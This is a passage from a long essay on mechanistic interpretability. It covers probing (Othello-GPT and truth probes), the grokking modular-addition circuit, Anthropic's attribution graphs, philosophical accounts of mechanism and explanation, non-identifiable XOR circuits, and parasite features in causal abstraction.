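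The Othello experiments provide good evidence that the model uses the information the probe found, because altering a tile led to particular new moves and not just worse ones. Li and colleagues also chose a target board that differed from the original in only one tile, which gives some protection against side effects. But their intervention relied on a single probe, and Harding notes that nothing in this type of method prevents it from disturbing other information.

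The last condition, that the activations should be able to *misrepresent* the property, addresses an old problem about information. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. In that sense there is no false information, so a state that only carried information could never be mistaken. Mutual information avoids this problem because it requires only a correlation, which can have exceptions.

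Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake made by the model. For example, suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports her explanation. Li and colleagues created an artificial case of misrepresentation when they flipped a tile, since the network's moves then suited the altered board instead of the real one. The championship version's illegal moves would allow a more natural test. A researcher could look for positions where the probe misclassifies a tile, correct the tile's representation, and see whether the illegal move disappears.

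Not everyone accepts Harding's condition that a representation must be capable of error. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for deciding when a state counts as a belief. Yetman leaves it out of his four conditions, two of which say that a state must contribute causally to robust behaviour related to the property. He argues that a good map can lead to reliable failure if its owner always holds it the wrong way round, and that a map with only the motorways right can serve a driver well. These cases show that an error in a representation does not by itself explain a failure. But Harding requires only that errors be possible, and some such condition seems necessary to say that a "dog snout" unit is wrong when it responds to a bear, rather than that it correctly represents snouts in general.

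### A content that the experiments cannot settle

Even if Othello-GPT meets all three conditions, its states could represent more than one thing. Suppose the probe classifies tile E6 as "mine". The state could represent a disc on a board, or it could represent a fact about the list of moves, namely that the player about to move was the last to place or turn over the disc on E6. These readings agree in every legal game because the moves determine the board. An intervention that changes what the state represents on one reading also changes what it represents on the other.

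Harding accepts that it may be genuinely indeterminate which of two properties a network represents when they are correlated in the training data and researchers cannot change the information about them separately. Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. He can still conclude that Othello-GPT has representations because his conditions concern what the state does. The prediction about the network's next move is the same on both readings of E6.

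### From observation to counterfactuals

The Othello studies moved from reading activations to changing them, which supported stronger claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this progress using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*. Its rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case), and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

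Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that influences both those activations and the refusal. The same distinctions apply to Othello-GPT.

| Evidence | Example from Othello | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
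|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe reads the tiles in new games | The board is decodable from this layer | The network uses the board to choose moves |
| Intervention | Flipping tiles changes the predicted moves across a set of positions | Changing these states changes the moves in the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works the same way in every position |
| Counterfactual | In one position, correcting E6 would have prevented an illegal move | The state of E6 made the difference in that position | Correcting E6 would have the same effect in other positions |

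Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Researchers can run the same network on the same input again with one change, which Yetman compares to having a time machine. The second run shows what the network would have done if the numbers they changed had been different. But to learn what it would have done if it had represented E6 correctly and everything else had been the same, researchers need to know which numbers represent E6 and which other states they should hold fixed. That knowledge is part of an interpretive theory, at least about this network.

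In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half of the claims could suggest more than the methods supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than its experiments, since some researchers may use a verb such as "encodes" by convention and others to make a causal claim.

A probing study that aims to show that a model uses the information a probe finds therefore now needs more than high accuracy and selectivity. Harding would want several probes, an intervention whose effect fits the property, and checks on what else the intervention changed. Joshi and colleagues would also want the researchers to state exactly what quantity they estimated and under what conditions they expect the result to hold.

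### Probes on unfamiliar data

The last of these requirements is often the hardest to meet. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to separate true statements from false ones. Yetman reports that the probes' accuracy on familiar kinds of statement ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance.

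A result below chance can help show what a probe is detecting. Suppose a probe responds to whether the words in a sentence usually go together. It would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Japan" as false, but it would also wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably found some feature that correlated with truth in the training data. Yetman replies that such a probe still reveals a real correlation with truth, and that indirect information can be useful, as when the brain learns about objects from patterns of light on the retina. This is a fair defence of the claim that the activations carry information, but it does not show that the probe would be reliable as a lie detector.

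More recent results are mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed, and attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should carry over to new cases. Yetman cites a 2025 study by Wu and others as evidence that probes detect representations more reliably than sparse autoencoders do. These findings are compatible, since one method can be more reliable than another and still fail on unfamiliar data.

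Such a failure also doesn't prove that the network lacks the property. A network might store praise for a film's acting along one direction and praise for its plot along another. A probe trained only on reviews of the acting would find the first direction and then do badly on reviews of the plot. Joshi and colleagues mention evidence that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions within a larger space that represents the concept.

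### Sound detectors with disputed contents

The board probe and the truth probe perform very differently on the four tests. The board probe predicts new cases well, as long as the new games follow the rules of Othello. The truth probe failed on sentences that differed from its training data by a single "not". The board probe also let researchers predict the results of interventions, including which moves should follow when a tile switches from one player to the other.

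Neither probe helps a person much in predicting behaviour without running the network, because a probe takes the network's activations as input. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can already predict that a well-trained network will make a legal move. The board probe adds a reason to expect a particular illegal move when the network's record of the board is wrong.

Rival readings are easier to rule out for some claims than for others. The arithmetic of "mine" and "yours" is evidence against the view that the network stores colours along simple directions, and results on negated sentences are evidence against the view that the early truth probes detected truth. No comparable experiment with legal games distinguishes a representation of the board from one of the history of moves. Nicholas Shea, a leading philosopher in this area, writes that there is not yet a strong consensus about the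 nature of representation, so researchers cannot use an accepted theory to decide which reading is right. A user who wants to know whose disc is on E6 can still rely on the probe, because its answer would be equally accurate on either reading.

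## What does a circuit diagram explain?

A probe can show that a network holds some information, and an intervention can show that the network uses it. With a circuit diagram, researchers make a larger claim about the steps the network takes to get from input to output. This claim is easiest to judge for a small network whose task has an exact mathematical theory.

### Addition on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 5, the numbers start again at 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this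 late generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights that the network places each number on a circle and adds by turning. With modulus 5, each step of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 504 degrees, a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The network stores each position as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle. For 3 these are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95. Writing *w* for 2π/5, which is 72 degrees in radians, the network can combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

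cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 3 and 4, the first gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

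The score is 1 for *c* = 2, 0.31 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4.

With modulus 113, on a circle where a step of 1 is a turn of 360/113 degrees, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network uses five circles, on which a step of 1 is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. Adding the five scores with equal weights gives 5 for the right answer and about −2 for an answer that is off by one.

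This account implies that the output depends on only ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the activations. When they kept only these ten directions, the network's loss on new sums halved. When they deleted only these ten, the loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a random guess among 113 answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores also seriously harmed performance, but removing any other frequency did not harm it.

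The simplified network adds better than the real one, which is a slight weakness because an explanation of a network should also cover its imperfections. This account leaves out about 5% of the variation in the scores, but that gap is small and the researchers could measure it.

Nanda and colleagues also used their account to study how the network learned. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. This effect began to grow after about 1,400 passes, long before the network improved on new sums. So the network had been building its method gradually while its test results stayed poor. They still could not predict when the improvement would come, and they note that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

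### Diagrams of a substitute

Nobody has a formula for the next word of a conversation, so researchers cannot look for one in a language model. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that does not need one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time.

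The method begins with a transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder except that it reads the input of a feed-forward layer and tries to predict the layer's output. In Anthropic's version, a latent that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*z*₁ + *D*₂₃*z*₂ + *D*₃₃*z*₃

Here *z*₁ lists the activations of the latents that read from layer 1, and the columns of *D*₁₃ are the directions in which they write to layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues call the latents features, and their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million of them. About 235 were active at each word or part of a word.

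They then build a *replacement model*, which replaces all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and keeps the attention heads unchanged. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To make the substitute fit one prompt more closely, the researchers record the transcoder's error at each layer and add it back as an *error node*. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at those recorded from the original. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but this agreement is no evidence for the diagram, because the error nodes guarantee it.

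The resulting *attribution graph* has arrows from earlier features to later ones. An arrow's strength is the earlier feature's activation times a connection weight, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a strength of 1.5. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, since nobody knows what produced them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. It typically removes nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

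People then group the remaining features by hand. In one example, the model completed the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers put them in one box because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The boxes in the published diagrams therefore depend on someone's judgement about what matters for the prompt, as well as on the feature labels.

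### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Others deal with rough size and promote sums near 92. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The model needs an intermediate step such as the feature for the pair, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot detect every sum of 5 and nothing else. The input to such a feature is *p*(*x*) + *q*(*y*), one contribution from each number, and the feature is active when this input is above a threshold. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. The inputs for these two sums total *p*(1) + *p*(2) + *q*(3) + *q*(4), and so do the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first pair are above the threshold, at least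 one of the second pair must be too, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. The model answered 98 when they suppressed the features for a final 6, and 91 when they suppressed those for a final 9. The first answer would fit a model that was now adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numerology. The test does support the separation of the paths, because the tens digit stayed the same when they disturbed the last-digit features.

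The researchers could also check their labels unusually well, by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots exposed several mistakes. Working from text examples alone, they had mislabeled the feature for the pair 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They wonder how much worse such mistakes must be for features related to refusing requests, where no one can plot every case.

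Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise says the graphs partially reveal the model's steps.

The failures include some simple cases. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had occurred earlier. It can't show how the model found the name, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed. The older diagram of the induction head circuit explains this step. In another case, the model refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why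 it refused.

### The proxy problem

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, which may compute the same output differently from the original model. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. A small example shows that it can arise even when the two models agree at every layer.

Suppose a network doubles its input and then triples the result. For an input of 2, the middle value is 4 and the output is 12. A substitute computes both numbers directly from the input, multiplying it by 2 to get the middle value and by 6 to get the output. The two networks agree on both values for every possible input. But if we set the middle value to 0, the original's output drops to 0 while the substitute's stays at 12. A diagram of the substitute would have two separate arrows from the input, instead of the original's chain from input to middle value to output.

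A cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, can introduce this mistake. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. With the cross-layer transcoder, one early feature replaces all seven. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer in the original model, the graph doesn't show it.

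The main check on whether a circuit diagram is right is to intervene on the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin", and the diagram suggests that it first works out "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would be hard pressed to explain this result on its own, although the diagram also shows such a shortcut working alongside the two steps.

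Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the agreement more broadly, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another according to the graph and the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. When they disturbed both the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to a step's immediate effects than to its distant ones. Nobody has yet proved an upper limit on how much the two computations can differ when the substitute reconstructs the original to a given accuracy, though Barez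 and colleagues hope someone will.

### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a result. In a bicycle, the pedals, chain and wheels are entities, and pushing, pulling and turning are activities. The organisation matters too, because the same parts loose in a box would not carry a rider.

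Craver later distinguished models that show how a mechanism might work from models that show how it actually works. He called a description with gaps a *mechanism sketch*. An untested attribution graph shows how a network might work, and its error nodes mark the gaps. Successful interventions on the original network can turn parts of the graph into an account of the actual mechanism. Nanda and colleagues have come much closer to a complete account for the modular addition network.

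An intervention may show that a part matters without showing what it does or how it works with other parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on mice. Neurons on both sides of the brain become active while a mouse prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the planning period ended. Either side could therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

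Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model sometimes make up for some of the loss. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on both the part that was changed and how the rest of the model responds. For the same reason, Haiku's answer of 98 shows that the features for a final 6 matter, but the claim about how the model adds last digits needs support from the rest of the graph and further interventions.

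The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook think only a coordinated study of this kind can show how a complex AI system works as a whole. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024), they criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers build a separate tool for each kind of question. One tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which parts of the input affected that decision most. Another shows a rejected loan applicant what change would have led to approval. Neither shows how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation, and Kästner and Crook argue that using more such tools independently would not help.

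They recommend studying a trained network as biologists study an organism, by looking for patterns, dividing the behaviour into functions, finding the parts responsible for each function, and manipulating those parts. The aim is to explain the system's *functional organisation*, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, several interpretability researchers similarly compare AI models to living organisms because nobody intentionally programmed the models' mechanisms.

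Kästner and Crook illustrate the need for such an account with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

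The example is good evidence that looking inside a network can help. It is weaker evidence that people need to understand the whole system, because one family of units was enough to explain this failure. Even without looking inside, a tester who knew that CLIP had learned from captioned images might have thought to try a written label.

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson raise an older objection to the biological strategy itself. They describe how scientists divide a system into parts with separate functions, and warn that this can fail for highly integrated systems, in which the parts do nothing intelligible on their own. They discuss neural networks as an example. Kästner and Crook can reply that they also count circuits and patterns spread over many units as functional parts. That answers the objection only for networks in which researchers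 find such parts.

An attribution graph for a single prompt also falls short of their aim because, like the tools they criticise, it explains one output at a time. Researchers would need to show how the same parts combine across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could do this for addition, but had trouble with ordinary language. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

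### Do networks contain explanations?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a more ambitious reason for studying mechanisms. According to its *Explanatory View*, a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that understanding something is closely related to compressing it. A physicist can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions with an equation and a few starting values. A network that handles new cases well must likewise have found regularities in its training data. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, five frequencies can replace a table with 12,769 entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

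The ideal explanation of a network in terms of its own learned structures has been called its *ur-explanation*. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, explanatory faithfulness is tested by comparing the intermediate activations that the explanation implies at each layer with the network's actual activations, over a given range of inputs.

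That test is too weak. In the example of doubling and tripling, the substitute matches the original's activations at every layer for every input but still gets the causal order wrong. To rule out the substitute, we would also have to require that the explanation and the network agree when someone changes an intermediate value.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could find such a requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which lists four defining features of its explanations. The table shows how these features apply to the two cases.

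| Mark | What it asks of an explanation | Modular addition network | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the trained network itself | It covers the whole network | It describes a substitute, which interventions connect to the original |
| Ontic | Its parts refer to things that are really in the network | The circles appear in the weights and activations | The features belong to the transcoder, and the original may or may not have them |
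| Causal-mechanistic | It shows step by step how causes lead to the output | It runs from the positions on the circles to the scores | It links features but omits how attention chooses what to move |
| Falsifiable | Some possible result would count against it | The network might have worked without the ten directions | A failed intervention counts against it, but a missing feature may not |

Lindsey and colleagues found that, before Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the word that will end the line are often active. They interpret this as planning. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and say that the model may not always plan or that the transcoder may have missed the features. As long as both explanations are possible, a poem without these features can't refute the claim that Haiku always plans.

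The word "ontic" refers to an old dispute about whether explanations are in the world or in what people say about it. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argued in 2005 that explaining is something scientists do, and that a mechanism by itself explains nothing. On their view, the mechanism in a network is explained only once someone has described it in terms that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can agree about the research this calls for, since they also want an explanation that people can understand. But the objection limits what follows from the Explanatory View, because even if every successful network contains a mechanism, people may not be able to describe it intelligibly.

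They recognise this and state the missing assumption. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The modular addition network supports the conjecture in one case, but a favourable one, because Nanda and colleagues chose a task with a simple mathematical structure.

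### What the mathematics added

The modular addition account does very well on the four earlier tests. Anyone who can add can predict the network's correct answers on new sums, but the account also predicts the scores of the wrong answers, and it explains about 95% of the variation in all the scores. It predicted which deletions would be harmless and which would ruin the network. A person can also reason with it without running anything, for example to see that with modulus 5 the two neighbours of the right answer must have equal scores. The deletions rule out the rival view that the trained network mostly relies on memorised sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can give a network a different method for the same task, so the account holds for the networks that Nanda and colleagues examined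 but not for every network that adds.

The results for attribution graphs are more mixed. Each graph describes the model's computation on one prompt, and it is often unclear how far it applies to others. It predicts the general direction of many interventions' effects, such as the change from Austin to Sacramento, but not the exact effects. The simplified diagram of boxes helps people predict what swapping one state for another will do, but the full graph is too large for that. Interventions can rule out a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin, but not many alternative explanations that differ in finer detail.

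Part of this difference is due to size, since the addition network has only one layer and its task has only 12,769 cases. Another pair of results shows more directly what the mathematics contributes. After the work on addition, researchers found no small set of frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime number, which suggested that these networks used a different and less interpretable method. But *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the researchers had used a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. The form suited to multiplication reveals the same kind of simple structure.

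We can see why by returning to modulus 5, where the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the next power is 1 again. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5, and subtract 4 because the powers repeat every four steps. This leaves an exponent of 1, so the answer is 2, which matches 12 modulo 5. If we arrange the numbers on a circle in the order of their exponents, multiplying by one of them is a rotation, just as adding was before. Someone who arranged them in the usual order would see no simple pattern in the same activations.

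Researchers knew from the mathematics where to look, whereas a sparse transcoder has to learn this from data. The mathematics also connected the steps. If a network stores numbers as positions on a circle and scores answers by their angles, something in between has to compute the cosine and sine of the combined angle, so Nanda and colleagues could check whether the feed-forward layer did. An attribution graph gives researchers no such basis for predicting a missing step. The researchers who traced Haiku's addition had some of this help, because they could check every sum with arithmetic, which also explained why features for pairs of digits were necessary.

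Mathematics played a role here similar to that of Dyson's derivation for Feynman diagrams, although Nanda and colleagues still had to measure how much their account left out. Every mathematician accepts the theory of addition involved, but it implies nothing about what makes a vector represent the number 3. The researchers did not have to settle that question, because a vector's position on each circle already determines how the rest of the network uses it.

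## Can different readings fit the same network equally well?

A hall light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, or XOR. There are at least two ways to work it out from the switches A and B:

- The *not-both* procedure is (A or B) and not (A and B). It checks that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up.
- The *only-one* procedure is (A and not B) or (B and not A). It checks whether A is up alone or B is up alone.

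The procedures give the same output for all four settings of the switches, so nobody can tell from a network's outputs which one it uses. Researchers look inside the network to find out. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out all rival explanations.

A small invented network shows why examining a network's insides may not be enough to choose between readings of it. It has four units, and the light is on when the total in the last column is above 0.5.

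| A | B | *h*₁ = A + B | *h*₂ = max(0, A + B − 1) | *h*₃ = max(0, A − B) | *h*₄ = max(0, B − A) | Total: *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we delete *h*₃ and *h*₄, the total becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, which is still correct, and the remaining units carry out the not-both procedure. If we delete *h*₁ and *h*₂ instead, the total is the same, but the remaining units carry out the only-one procedure. A researcher looking for a small circuit that computes XOR by itself could find either pair. She would be wrong only if she claimed that the network computes XOR only that way.

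The labels can conflict more directly. The unit *h*₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Its label is "at least one switch is up" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and "both switches are up" if we set it between 1 and 2. Either label is consistent with the network's output in every row, because the other three units already determine it.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list and test the possible explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tried two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. In one, they found a circuit that performs the task and then labeled its units with logical operations. In the other, they started with a procedure and searched the network for states that match its steps.

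| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the job? | 85 different circuits compute XOR perfectly on their own |
| What do the units of a given circuit compute? | Each circuit has 535.8 consistent sets of labels on average |
| Which procedure do the network's states match? | Both of the procedures tested match perfectly |
| Where in the network is a given procedure? | The search found 159 perfect matches for the two procedures, in different places |

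The circuits and their labels alone give 45,543 explanations. Many of these place similar steps in different units, so they represent fewer distinct ways of computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues found 56 logical formulas for XOR up to the depth they allowed. But they had already ignored trivial differences, such as swapping the names 0 and 1, and they consider most of the 45,543 explanations incompatible.

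As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the procedure-first strategy. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it had fewer units to spare for each operation, but the reduction levelled off after about four operations.

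These are toy networks, and large language models might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Swapping states between two inputs

The procedure-first strategy relies on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Roughly, changing corresponding parts of the two should have the same effect. Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*, which take a value computed from one input (the source) and patch it into the computation for another (the base).

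Suppose we want to know whether *h*₂ in the four-unit network corresponds to "A and B" in the not-both procedure. Both switches are up in the base, and only A is up in the source.

1. We run the procedure on the source and record the value of "A and B", which is 0.
2. We run the procedure on the base but replace its "A and B" with this 0. At least one switch is up and "both" is now false, so the light should be on.
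3. We run the network on the source and record *h*₂, which is also 0.
4. We run the network on the base with this value of *h*₂. The total is 2 − 0 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the light is on, as the procedure predicted.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the two results agree. For *h*₂, the results agree for all 16 pairs.

If we test *h*₁ as "A or B" in the same way, only 14 agree. When only A is up and we insert the value of *h*₁ from a source with both switches down, we predict that the light will go off, but *h*₃ keeps it on. The test has therefore detected the other circuit. It also helps us label *h*₁. With both switches down, raising *h*₁ from 0 to 1 turns the light on, but swapping between 1 and 2 never changes the result. This favours the label "at least one switch is up".

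Interchange interventions are a stricter test than checking outputs or deleting units, but they don't guarantee a unique answer. In Méloux and colleagues' trained network, two different procedures both scored perfectly.

### When the translation does the work

In large networks, a variable rarely corresponds to a single unit. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, φ, which translates the activations *h* into new coordinates φ(*h*). They swap one coordinate between source and base, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. A popular method, Distributed Alignment Search, trains the map to make the network's responses match the algorithm's.

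The answer depends on which maps researchers allow. In 2025, Denis Sutter and others showed that if the map φ can be any reversible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

Roughly, this holds because a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table if no two inputs put the network in exactly the same state. Each state then identifies its input, so the map can assign it the intermediate value that the algorithm would compute for that input. After the swap, the map can assign a state that leads to the required output. The match is therefore evidence only of the map's flexibility, much as a probe's success may show only that the probe is powerful enough to compute a sentence's grammar itself.

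The linear representation hypothesis blocks this argument. If networks store concepts as directions, φ only needs to rotate the activation space, or at most stretch it as well, and such a map cannot contain a lookup table. So researchers who use causal abstraction need a theory of encoding before they can say what a good score means. But if they assume linear encoding and allow only rotations, they might miss a procedure that the network uses, because some networks seem to store information in nonlinear ways, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier.

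### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a language model has a coordinate *g*, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and no later part of the model uses it. Another coordinate, *n*, determines the verb. The model uses "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has the coordinates (*g*, *n*) = (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

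Now we choose the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes. The phrases differ along it only because of gender. If we move the "man" phrase to the "woman" phrase's position on the diagonal, we add 1 to both coordinates and get (0, 0.5). Since *n* is now positive, the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although it ignores *g*.

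Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that one can find parasite features with a linear map whenever the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups and a suitable steering direction exists, and with a rotation under stricter conditions.

They then looked for them in real models. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they trained a map on the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. With Llama 3.1, they tested the more plausible hypothesis that the model tracks whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so inserting the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change 91 to 81. In both cases, rotations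 alone did not work reliably, but rotations followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates produced strong effects.

Sutter and colleagues then examined the two coordinates and found reasons to doubt that Llama has a carry variable. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. They could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use them, but not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

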